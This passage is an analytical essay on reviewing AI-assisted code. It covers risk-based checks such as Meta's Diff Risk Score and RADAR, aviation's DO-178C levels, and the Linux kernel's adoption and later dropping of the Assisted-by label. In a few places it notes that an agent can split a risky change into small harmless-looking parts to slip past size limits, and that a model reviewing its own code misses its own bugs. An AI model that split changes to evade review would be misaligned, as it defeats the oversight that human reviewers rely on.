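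File lists are crude, however. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta once had experts choose which parts of the code engineers could not change during busy periods. The experts had to keep updating the list, and it blocked even changes that only added a comment to a listed file.

Other checks limit the damage from faults that reviewers miss. Automated tests run on every change. In a gradual or "canary" release, the company gives the new version to a few users first and watches for errors. Suppose a service has a million users and a fault locks out one in 50. If the company releases the change to 1% of users first, the fault locks out 200 people instead of 20,000. Engineers can then restore the previous version or switch the new feature off. Restoring old code doesn't bring back deleted data, though, so changes to stored data need more checking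 before release.

### How aviation sets the level of checking

DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, applies the same principle much more strictly. Engineers assess what would happen if a piece of software failed, then assign it a level from A to E. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

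| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Much smaller safety margins or a heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | No requirement |
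| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Consider one line of a program that controls a door:

```
if on_ground and speed_low: unlock_door()
```

At level C, one test with both conditions true is enough, because it runs the whole line. Level B also requires a test in which the door stays locked. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. These show that either condition being false is enough to keep the door locked.

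The standard's levels don't depend on who wrote the code. Authorship matters only in that, for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, someone other than the developer must do the checking. If a team uses a tool to replace a required step and doesn't verify its output, the standard requires a formal assessment of the tool. By that logic, a team could use a model's code without assessing the model if it verified the code as thoroughly as a person's. Few web companies could afford level A checks on every change, so they need an inexpensive way to decide which changes deserve the most attention.

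### Three changes under two rules

Suppose an online shop receives three code changes in one morning. A chatbot corrected a spelling mistake on a help page. An engineer manually edited the line that sets when a customer's login expires. An agent wrote a database migration (a script that changes how data is stored) that combines two address columns into a new one and deletes the originals. The shop could require a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change, or it could set its checks by risk.

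| Change | Authorship-based rule | Risk-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix by AI | Senior engineer's sign-off | Automated tests only |
| Login edit by a person | Ordinary review | Security team's approval; release to 1% of users first |
| Database migration by an agent | Senior engineer's sign-off | Database team's approval; trial run on a copy; backup |

Under the authorship-based rule, a senior engineer reviews the help page, while the login edit gets no extra attention, even though a small mistake there could leave customers logged in forever. Both rules send the migration for closer review, but the authorship-based rule does so only if the shop knows that AI was involved. If a developer submits the agent's script from their own account without a label, it gets an ordinary review under that rule, whereas the risk-based rule still sends it to the database team.

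A label would still help the database team, who could ask whether the agent had looked at real addresses or only guessed their format from the column names.

A risk-based rule can also misclassify a change. Web browsers send a site the address of the page a visitor came from in a field called "Referer", a misspelling that is part of the web's standards. Correcting the spelling on a help page does no harm, but correcting it in code that reads the field could stop the program from finding it. An exemption for spelling fixes would let the code change skip the checks, while an exemption for help pages would not. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which suggests "fast lanes" for low-risk changes, calls this kind of misclassification a potentially critical drawback.

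### Meta's Diff Risk Score

A company can train a model to predict which changes will cause trouble, rather than rely on lists. Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change, or diff, is to cause a severe incident that affects users. Meta investigates each incident and identifies the diff, if any, that caused it, so the model can learn from past examples.

The version in use in 2024 added up weighted measurements, including how many files the diff changed, how complex those files were, whether they had been involved in earlier incidents and whether they belonged to a critical service. Two other measurements described the author: how many diffs they had landed before, and whether they had created the file. Abreu and colleagues then trained language models on past diffs to score risk. The models were given the diff's title, test plan and changed lines, and predicted 1 if the diff would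 cause an incident or 0 if it would not. The risk score was the probability of a 1. The models were given no information about the author's experience.

Meta sets the threshold by the share of diffs it is willing to block. At weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix problems, it blocks the riskiest 5%. It blocks 10% at an intermediate setting and 50% during periods such as Black Friday. A developer whose diff is blocked can wait, make it less risky or ask a manager for an exception. Abreu and colleagues tested the models on diffs from July to October 2023, all later than those in the training data.

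| Diffs blocked | Incidents caught by random blocking | By weighted measurements | By the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The test included about 181,000 diffs, of which 305 caused severe incidents. At the 5% setting, the best model would block about 9,050 diffs and catch 80 of the incidents, just over a quarter. Only about 1 in 113 blocked diffs would have caused a severe incident. A detector of AI-written code with that record would be useless for enforcing a ban. The same record is more tolerable in a risk score, because a wrong flag delays a change without accusing anyone of lying.

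Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024, the score let engineers land more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with minimal effect on Meta's products. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a similar move away from freezes at an unnamed large company that handles tens of thousands of pull requests a day.

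*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of how to handle flagged diffs, run on more than 15,000 of Meta's riskiest. In one group, the software assigned an additional expert reviewer and showed the author a warning, which the author could bypass by giving a reason. This raised the share of diffs that ended up below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, and reviewing took only 0.45% longer. This shows that people acted on the warnings, but it is less certain that the warnings prevented incidents, because the threshold uses the model's own score.

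Amazon's Prime Video has tried to predict risk without any data about developers, partly to protect their privacy. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, report that their model caught 79% of risky changes and that 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. These figures are far better than Meta's, but the test was easier because about 5% of the changes were risky, against 0.17% at Meta, and because the method of testing normally mixes older and newer changes. The more useful finding is that the structure and complexity of the code predicted risk better than the size of the change. The model's F1 score was 0.81 with only measures of structure and complexity, compared with 0.57 with only measures of size, such as the number of lines added.

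### Changes that nobody reviews

Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain that the number of diffs per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while a falling share got a review within 24 hours. The company built a system called RADAR to handle the safest ones. Many of these come from "runbooks", stored prompts that tell an agent how to do a routine job such as removing unused code. A runbook's diff must pass several checks:

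1. The runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have reversed or rejected its changes.
2. The diff must not touch excluded code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules.
3. Its risk score must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the runbook has a strong record.
4. An AI reviewer must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and must place every edit in a safe category, such as added tests. Any sign of a bug or security flaw sends the diff to a person.
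5. The approved diff waits before landing, so that a person can still reject it.

RADAR also uses authorship, first separating diffs submitted by bots from those submitted by people. By default, an engineer's diff must be among the safest 5%, a stricter limit than the one for runbooks. Meta can tell bot submissions from human ones by account, without labels or detectors, although Adams and colleagues acknowledge that AI help with engineers' own diffs blurs the categories.

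RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 diffs and landed about 332,000. People reverted the diffs it landed a third as often as other diffs, and those diffs caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These comparisons can't show that skipping human review is safe, because RADAR selects the least risky diffs. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is better evidence, though it depends on their judgement after the fact.

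### More changes than people can check

A fault may do the same harm whoever wrote it, but AI increases the number of changes and therefore the number of faults. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) cites GitHub's count of one billion commits in 2025. By early April 2026, GitHub was processing 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Suppose a company receives 10,000 changes a week and its experts can examine the riskiest 5%, or 500. If the number of changes rises 14-fold, the same experts can examine only the riskiest 0.36%. Even if AI-written changes are no more likely to be faulty than people's, there will be 14 times as many faults.

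Torvalds has also complained about volume. PC Gamer's *The continued flood of AI reports* quotes him saying that AI-generated bug reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Bug reports aren't code changes, but they also take up maintainers' time.

One option is to limit how much anyone can submit. Meta sets a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs for each runbook, and an open project could limit how many pull requests a contributor has open at once. These limits treat someone who writes 40 careless patches by hand the same as someone who generates them with AI. They work less well when many newcomers each send one patch or when one person opens several accounts.

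A project can also limit the size of each change. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent that submits small improvements to code at the financial data company Bloomberg. Reviewers accepted 32 of its pull requests, 28 of them without further edits, and rejected seven, four of which were accidental duplicates. The team now automatically rejects any of the agent's pull requests over 100 lines. This limit saves reviewers' time, but the Prime Video results suggest that size is a poor guide to danger. The shop's migration, for example, might be only five lines long. A size limit may also affect AI-written changes more often. In a small sample of 41 agent and 58 human commits, Khosravani and Mockus found that 34% of the agent commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of the human ones.

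Another option is to require submitters to explain their changes, since polished code no longer shows that they understand it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Respondents generally did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They cared more about whether the change had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would respond and maintain it later. These are self-reports, and reviewers may treat actual changes differently.

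A reviewer can ask a specific question to test whether the submitter understands the change. For the migration, they might ask what happens to a customer who has filled in only one of the two address columns. But the submitter can paste the question into a model and send back its answer, as some Rust contributors have done. A correct answer still helps the reviewer judge the change, but it doesn't show that the submitter could repair the script if it failed. A company can ask the engineer in person, which most open projects can't do with a stranger.

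### Shared mistakes and split changes

Risk scores usually rate each change separately, so they can miss the danger from several changes together. Suppose 100 changes each have a 1% chance of containing a fault. If the faults are independent, fewer than one in a million such batches will have ten or more faulty changes. But if one model wrote all 100, and there is a 1% chance that it misuses a function they all use, every change will be faulty in one batch out of 100. Each change has the same 1% risk in both cases, but a company can repair one or two failures much more easily than 100 at once.

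A reviewer that uses the same model that wrote the code may share its misunderstanding. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) answers "They Don't" in its full title. Tests that people write from the program's requirements, or a reviewer based on a different model, are less likely to repeat the mistake.

Records of authorship can help people find such repeated mistakes, which is why kernel developer Steve Rostedt supported them, according to the Linux news site LWN. Searching the code for the mistake needs no records and would also find copies that people wrote. But the search may miss mistakes if the same misunderstanding produced different code.

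A contributor can also divide a risky change into parts that each look safe. The first part might add a way to log in that no other code uses. A second adds a setting that can turn it on, and a third changes that setting from "off" to "on". The third part changes only one word, but it exposes every customer to any fault in the first. Developers often split their work because small changes are easier to review. An agent can split a change with almost no effort, and a 100-line limit gives it a reason to do so.

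The remedy is to check the combined effect before the feature reaches users. A project can score all the parts of a task together and require the login code's owners to approve the change that turns the feature on. Settings also need their own checks. Meta says they are another large source of incidents, and it has started building models that predict the risk of changing them.

### Scores trained on people's code

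Abreu and colleagues trained their models on diffs from January 2022 to May 2023, before developers widely used coding agents, so some of the signs of risk may be less reliable now. An engineer who has landed 2,000 diffs probably knows the code well, but that record is little help in judging a change that an agent wrote under the engineer's account. A detailed test plan may also be weaker evidence of care when a model can write one in seconds.

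Such models lose accuracy even when people write all the code. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the characteristics of faulty changes shift over time. A company can retrain its model, but it often learns that a change was faulty only when something breaks, so the training data lag behind the tools developers are using.

Some evidence suggests that risk scores can work outside the setting in which they were trained. When Abreu and colleagues tried their best model on another part of Meta, it caught 21.9% of severe incidents at the 5% setting, compared with 26.2% in the original part. But those diffs came from the same company and period, so the test doesn't show how the score would perform on code from current agents.

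To find out, a company would have to compare how often the score catches faults in AI-written and human-written changes. It would need to know who wrote the changes it compares, but a sample is enough. The AI-written changes could come from agents with their own accounts. Human-written changes are harder to collect because a change from an engineer's account may also contain AI-written code.

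## What happened when the Linux kernel required labels

The Linux kernel's maintainers agreed on a labelling rule at their summit in December 2025 and decided to drop it at the next one, in October 2026. They argue on public mailing lists, so their reasons for both decisions are unusually well documented.

### The first proposal, and the case for the cover letter

Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed in July 2025 that contributors disclose any tool, AI or not, that had generated a substantial part of a patch. They would add a trailer such as `Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3` and, where possible, include the prompt.

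Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that developers had long submitted automatically formatted code and generated tests without labelling them. A tool's name also doesn't show how the contributor used it. He wanted the information in the cover letter, where a contributor could explain that a model wrote part of the patch series and that they then removed the parts that went wrong. Kees Cook agreed and asked what software would ever read the trailer.

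Gilbert had several uses in mind for the trailer. It would let people trace AI-written code if copyright problems arose or if one tool kept missing the same check. It would credit the makers of good tools, and it might prompt contributors to review a model's output before sending it. It would also help projects that ban AI-written code but copy code from the kernel. Most of these uses need a permanent record, but a cover letter can be just as effective at prompting contributors to be careful.

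Steve Rostedt wanted disclosure because he had received a patch without knowing that it was entirely AI-written. He learned this from *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025), which reported on a talk by Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who was using language models in this work. Rostedt wrote that if he had known, he would have examined the patch more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake. He suggested treating AI like another developer, so that contributors would credit a tool whenever they would have credited a person for the same help.

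A few months before he wrote the kernel's labeling rule, Levin doubted that anyone could define when a tool's help requires credit. He gave the example of Clippy, a program that checks Rust code and can print a corrected version of a line it flags. He asked whether a developer who copies in the correction should credit Clippy, and whether the answer changes if Clippy applies the correction itself. He expected the same difficulty with autocompletion.

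### A rule that was both optional and compulsory

According to It's FOSS, attendees at the December 2025 summit agreed that a human must be responsible for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to put something in writing but did not commit to enforcing it. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, posted the text on 23 December, and it shipped with Linux 7.0. He also added a pointer in the project's README so that coding agents would find and follow the instructions.

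The trailer's name came from an earlier experiment. Levin had first credited a model with Co-developed-by, and David Hildenbrand suggested a new trailer such as Assisted-by, as LWN reported in 2025. Cook had pointed out the problem with Co-developed-by, which goes with a Signed-off-by line that a model can't legally provide. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* gives the format and an example:

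```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The optional tools at the end are specialised ones that analyse or rewrite code. Contributors were told not to list basic tools such as Git, compilers and editors.

Under this document, contributions "should" include the trailer to help track "the evolving role of AI in the development process". The kernel's general guide to submitting patches was stricter. Anyone who used an advanced coding tool would "need to acknowledge" it with the trailer, and failing to do so "may impede the acceptance of your work". Layton later proposed deleting this wording. A third document, which grew out of guidelines that Hansen (2025), in *[PATCH] [v2] Documentation*, had drafted, asked contributors to disclose code-generation tools in general.

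Kernel developers run a script called checkpatch on their patches to catch mistakes in form. For the first few months, it gave an error message to contributors who followed the labelling rule. Bart Van Assche reported the problem in March 2026. The script did not recognise the new Assisted-by trailer and tried to parse the model's name as an email address. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, supplied a fix that month. The script then accepted correct labels, but it could not detect when one was missing.

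### Whether anyone could enforce it

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed shortening the trailer, adding that he would rather abolish disclosure. He wrote that most people apart from core contributors didn't care about the rule and would not disclose. The next day Jeff Layton sent a patch to delete the requirement, arguing that not everyone followed it, that it was free advertising for AI companies, and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information.

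Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, answered the first point by saying that the project should get people to follow the rule. If he suspected someone had left out the label, he could ask them to add it, "and if they lie, well, that's on them". This resembles the reasoning behind Rust's policy, which also tries to make contributors choose between disclosing and lying.

Vlastimil Babka thought enforcement was impossible. A maintainer can confront a contributor over a patch with many signs of AI, but the contributor can deny using it, and "there is no definite proof". He believed this had already happened in memory management, the part of the kernel that allocates memory to programs, though without proof he couldn't be sure. He concluded that the rule penalised people who disclosed their use of AI, so they would stop disclosing it.

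Laurent Pinchart answered that hiding AI use also carries a risk. He said kernel development relies on trust, and maintainers will demand more of a contributor who deceives them or reject their patches. He hoped that most contributors who knew about the rule would obey it, though he admitted this might be naive. Losing maintainers' trust is a real threat to someone who plans to contribute for years, but it matters much less to someone who wants one patch accepted. It also requires a maintainer who is willing to act on a suspicion.

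Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviews memory-management patches, told a contributor that there was overwhelming evidence they were submitting "AI slop", meaning poor material that people generate with AI and barely check, and that they would have to rebuild trust. The kernel therefore did have a penalty for concealing AI use: the loss of a maintainer's trust. But imposing it drew Stoakes into a long and draining argument with other developers who disagreed with him.

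Babka wanted to drop the label and let maintainers give low priority to whatever they considered slop, without having to prove anything. Jori Koolstra already ignored first-time contributors' patches that seemed to be AI-generated, because the purpose of reviewing newcomers' patches was to draw people into the community. Stoakes agreed with the aim but wanted the project to say explicitly that maintainers could do this. Such a policy would save maintainers a great deal of time, but it would also leave some newcomers who had used no AI without a reply or an explanation, since style is weak evidence of who wrote a patch.

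Some labels were missing because contributors didn't know about the rule. Pinchart passed on a remark by Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and edits LWN, that many were unaware of it. Pinchart suggested publicising the rule better or rewriting the instructions so that agents would reliably add the trailer. Either could have raised the number of labels considerably. For people who refused to add the label, he suggested a clear message that the community would support maintainers who pushed back.

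### What the label was for

Kroah-Hartman defended the label as an aid to review, which had little to do with the purpose stated in the documentation. "I don't care about stats", he wrote on 2 July; he wanted to know how to review the patch in front of him. The next day he added that a patch made with a language model needed a different kind of evaluation. He said the label was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. Pinchart also used the information to decide how to review a patch and how soon, but he needed it only when the patch arrived and in a form that a person could read, which supports disclosure but gives little support for a trailer.

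Layton then clarified that he had no strong preference about keeping the label. He wanted to know its intended use first, because that could determine what to collect and in what format. If most labels are missing, a count of AI-assisted patches is misleading, but a label on a single patch can still help its reviewer.

Hildenbrand, who had suggested the name Assisted-by, found that the label barely helped him. He cared about how a contributor had used AI, and he couldn't tell that even when the label was there. A contributor who had a model translate the commit message would add the same line as one who had it design and write the whole patch. When the label was missing, he couldn't tell whether the contributor had used AI at all.

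Krzysztof Kozlowski argued that the label could do harm because slop would never carry it. He would see it only on reasonable patches, where it would prejudice him against good work. He preferred to decide based on whether he trusted the contributor, whatever tool they used. He also doubted that labels would help with copyright, because he could not see the project reverting every labelled commit after a court ruling.

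Stoakes replied that incomplete information was better than none. He said the labels helped in his own reviews because they let him raise the subject of AI without accusing anyone. He also thought that without a rule, people would feel free to do as they liked. He and Kozlowski were partly describing different patches. Labels help reviewers start a useful conversation with honest contributors, but they do nothing about the slop that both of them wanted to stop. Nobody in the exchange had compared how many faults reviewers found with and without labels, so the only evidence that labels are useful is Rostedt's one patch and several maintainers' impressions.

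Christoph Hellwig thought the useful disclosures were the scripts that developers include when they use a tool such as Coccinelle. Another developer can run the script and check that it produces the same change. A prompt is less useful for this because a model may write different code from the same prompt.

### Shorter labels, and labels that maintainers deleted

The complaint about advertising was the easiest to settle, because "Assisted-by: LLM" would suit everyone involved. Brauner disliked seeing the kernel's history promote proprietary products, and Kroah-Hartman didn't mind how the trailer was worded as long as it stayed. He added that some people liked to show off their model, while some companies refused to let the model's name appear. Theodore Ts'o mentioned developers who might be using unreleased products with secret names.

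Hildenbrand and Ryabitsev each suggested ways to add what the short form left out:

| Form of the label | Suggested by | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus` | Levin's document | Which product and model helped |
| `Assisted-by: LLM` | Brauner | That some language model helped |
| `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases` | Hildenbrand | What it did, in the contributor's words |
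| `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` | Ryabitsev | What it did, in short terms that software could count |

Ryabitsev had found it easy to teach an agent to add such terms itself, so contributors wouldn't have to. Hildenbrand's other examples included "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". That label would be the most useful to a reviewer, but contributors who don't understand their code are probably the least likely to add it.

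Brauner responded differently to Hildenbrand's wish for detail, suggesting that each part of the kernel set its own rule in place of the kernel-wide one, because he couldn't see who would enforce a detailed rule everywhere. Several parts already have their own pages of instructions for contributors. Under his proposal, the memory-management developers could have asked for a full account of AI use while those in Brauner's own area asked for nothing.

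The short form had the most support. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed it on 22 July, but he was nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set policy. He also reported that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by trailers from patches before accepting them, and asked whether the shorter form would stop this. Even a contributor who followed the rule could therefore end up with an unlabelled commit. Linuxiac gives the trailer in its short form in October, but the kernel's published guide has the longer one, so it is unclear whether the change ever took full effect.

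### The decision in Prague

The maintainers met again in Prague on 8 October 2026 and decided to drop the requirement. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that a message to the kernel mailing list announced the decision. Levin sent it the next day, with a patch to delete the rule he had written ten months earlier and remove checkpatch's support for the trailer. According to Linuxiac, Levin explained in his revised proposal that many contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers couldn't tell from the trailer whether AI was involved.

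Slashdot's headline overstates the decision. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes LWN's account of the meeting: "maintainers still want to know about how a patch was created". They agreed that this information need not go into the permanent history and suggested putting it in the cover letter instead, as Ryabitsev had 15 months earlier. The separate document on generated content remains in force, and Pinchart had pointed out in July that it clearly asks contributors to disclose code-generation tools.

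Kroah-Hartman, the label's most prominent defender in July, now supported removing it. The low count may have persuaded him, because when most AI-assisted patches lack the label, reviewers may wrongly assume that a person wrote the unlabelled ones. Pinchart still wanted clear expectations about AI use, even if some contributors ignored them. As of 16 October, several prominent maintainers supported Levin's patch, but nobody had merged it. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, considered it certain to go ahead.

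Moving disclosure to the cover letter deals with the advertising and the complaint about clutter in the history, and it gives contributors room to explain how they used a model. Linus Torvalds provided an example within days of the summit, when he submitted ten patches made with Claude Code. According to a New Stack report quoted by Slashdot, he explained that the assistant had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. This explanation gave reviewers more guidance on where to look than any form of the trailer could have. They then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations run in a particular order.

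Disclosure in a cover letter doesn't prevent concealment, though, because someone who left out a one-line trailer can just as easily leave out a sentence. When contributors do disclose AI use there, the information stays in the mailing list's archive, where it is harder to count. In 2025 Ryabitsev was open to a standard footer for cover letters, which would let people search the archive for AI-assisted patches.

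The LPAR post objects that when serious faults appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether a model introduced them. That is a fair description of what the project gives up, although it was already largely true because so many labels were missing. The post also argues that hiding which parts are AI-written will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where AI output has no copyright. This objection overstates what the trailer recorded, because the trailer applied to a whole commit, covered everything from a translated message to a complete patch, and never identified which lines a model had written.

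### How many labels were missing

Levin's proposal contains the best available count. Linux 7.3 had 18,533 commits up to its seventh release candidate, excluding merges, and about 10% of them, or roughly 1,850, were labelled with an Assisted-by trailer. The proposal describes actual AI use as much wider but gives no figure. The table shows what 10% would mean at three possible levels of AI use, assuming every label is correct.

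| Commits that were really AI-assisted | Share of those with a label | AI-assisted share of unlabelled commits |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 67% | 6% |
| 30% | 33% | 22% |
| 60% | 17% | 56% |

In the first case, the rule works fairly well, and a reviewer can usually assume that an unlabelled commit is a person's own work. In the last case, that assumption is wrong more than half the time. The number of labels is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to tell which one is real.

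Some evidence points towards the lower rows. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported Torvalds's view of the latest kernel and added that one part, BPF, had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But "most of the progress" isn't a share of commits, and if Torvalds was describing a later version than the one Levin counted, the comparison is only approximate.

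The count is hard to interpret as a measure of honesty for two other reasons. It includes only commits that maintainers accepted, so it would miss even a large number of low-quality, unlabelled AI patches if maintainers rejected them. It also counts a patch as unlabelled if a maintainer deleted the contributor's label. Honest contributors may therefore have labelled more patches, and reviewers may have received far more undisclosed AI work, than the 10% figure suggests.

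### The reviewer who left

Stoakes gave up his memory-management reviewing in November. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as estimating that AI slop made up "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". He said it was already wasting too much time and that this was only the start. The article also mentions a shortage of reviewers. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* cites a study reporting that up to 25% of new pull requests were slop. His estimate may be higher because his part of the kernel received more slop than most, or he may have counted more strictly.

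The dates don't support blaming Stoakes's departure on the October decision. He had argued for the label in July, but he described the same problem then, while the rule was in force, and he left only a month after the decision. As Kozlowski had predicted, the label had not protected him from slop. Stoakes repeatedly asked for permission to dismiss such patches quickly, and a label helps with that only when the sender supplies it.

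Kernel developers have also been adopting defences that don't depend on labels. Posch describes a bot called Sashiko that reviews patches, and an August announcement by Jakub Kicinski that developers had secured a budget for reviewing patches with Meta's models. They run several models on each patch, whoever wrote it, to weed out false findings. According to the LWN account that LPAR quotes, Torvalds also told the summit that it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute. Stoakes had already written in July that newcomers would have to start with no trust and build it up.

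### How far the result applies to companies

The kernel's labelling rule was more like a request than a requirement. One document used "should" where another used "need to", Levin had not committed to enforcing either, and some maintainers worked against the rule. No software rejected unlabelled patches, and the strongest penalty was for a maintainer to distrust or reject the sender. The low count is good evidence that such a request doesn't produce reliable labels. It is much weaker evidence of how many people would comply if the rule were clear, agents added the label by default and maintainers reliably backed one another.

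A company that controls its engineers' tools can refuse commits without an authorship record, and an engineer who lies risks being fired rather than losing a stranger's respect. Babka's objection is weaker there because the company may have logs to check a denial against. His other objection still applies if disclosure slows reviews and the engineer can avoid the logs.

Employers already affected the kernel's labels. Kroah-Hartman knew of companies that would not let their developers name a model, and those developers can't follow a rule that requires the name. Lyude Paul described a different kind of pressure in a message that Corbet shared, arguing that a project's limits on AI use may be the only thing that lets people who need their jobs contribute responsibly "without repercussion from employers". Those developers would have no outside rule to point to when they worked on their employer's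 own code.

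## Why developers understate or overstate their use of AI

How reliable a label is depends on what the developer gains or loses by adding it. Consider a developer who has used AI and cares only about their own time. Hiding the AI use pays when:

```
cost of the label > chance of being caught × penalty
```

Suppose labelling a change as AI-written adds 2 hours of delay, and a developer who hides AI use has a 5% chance of being caught. Hiding it saves the developer time on average unless the penalty takes more than 2 / 0.05 = 40 hours of their time, a full working week. If labelled changes also need a second reviewer and the delay grows to 6 hours, the penalty has to exceed 120 hours. Few volunteer projects can impose a penalty that large.

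Stricter review of labelled changes can therefore reduce the total number of faults found. Suppose 100 AI-written changes contain one fault each, and unlabelled changes get ordinary review, which catches half of the faults. If review of labelled changes catches 60% and developers label 80 of the changes, reviewers find 58 faults in total. If it catches 80% but developers label only 20, reviewers find 56.

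Developers have a reason to disclose AI use if the label brings them help. If the label adds 2 hours but a reviewer who knows about the AI use saves the developer 3 hours of debugging, disclosure saves a net 1 hour, which makes it worthwhile even if nobody ever gets caught hiding AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) gives an example from Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services. Terraform's maintainers ask people who submit a change through an agent to say so in the title "for expedited processing", though the faster answer could be a rejection.

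Protection from blame can work in the same way. Suppose 1 in 20 changes causes a serious fault, and the developer is spared 40 hours of trouble over each fault if the employer knows AI was used. That protection saves the developer an average of 2 hours per change, which is enough to cancel the delay. It also gives the developer less reason to check the model's work.

Many developers are more honest than this model assumes. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025) surveyed 111 developers for *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, and 76.6% said they always or sometimes declare AI-generated code. Some did so for ethical reasons, and others to track the code for later review and debugging. The remaining 23.4% said they never declare it.

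### Experiments with identical work

One drawback of labeling code as AI-assisted is the harm to the developer's reputation. Researchers can measure this harm by showing people the same work with and without a statement that AI helped.

In research at a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues had 1,026 engineers review the same Python code, which the researchers attributed to a man or a woman who had or had not used AI. According to *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), reviewers rated the supposed author's competence 9% lower on average when they believed AI had helped, and the drop was larger for women and older workers. Dataconomy (2025) gives the average ratings as 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, on an 11-point scale. Ratings for women fell by 0.83 points, which implies a drop of about 0.4 for men if the groups were equally large.

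The penalty for using AI came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that these reviewers rated AI users 0.46 standard deviations lower (a measure of how widely ratings vary), compared with 0.02 lower among reviewers who used AI. At the company studied, 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. If both penalties stayed the same where 98% of reviewers used AI, the average penalty would fall to about 0.03 standard deviations.

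Butler and colleagues tested a similar group at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether each commit message disclosed AI use and whether the author was a beginner or a principal engineer. The AI label lowered competence ratings by 0.03 on a standardised scale, a difference that chance could easily explain, while the principal engineer title raised them by 0.18. Participants were comfortable disclosing their own AI use, with an average rating of 6.17 on a 7-point scale.

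The researchers did not check who noticed the label, so some reviewers may have missed it. Reviewers brought up AI in 28 of 238 written comments on labelled code and in 7 of 236 on unlabelled code, so at least some of them noticed it. The result is also limited to ratings in an experiment at one company that sells AI coding tools. But it fits the pattern among the AI users in the earlier experiment, and the sample was large enough to detect a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found.

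Outside software, the penalty seems more persistent. Butler and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, even if they had used it only for proofreading. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but it did not disappear. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups, so the penalty was not just for needing help.

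Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, ran a similar test with nearly 1,000 American office workers. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. In companies that openly celebrate AI use, the belief that AI users are lazy almost vanished. A developer at Microsoft may therefore lose no respect by adding an AI label, though they would lose some in a project where few reviewers use AI.

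### What reviewers do with a disclosed change

Reputation matters less to a contributor who only wants a change accepted soon. Rahman and colleagues asked the 239 reviewers in their survey how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for four of the eight kinds of change.

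| Change | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
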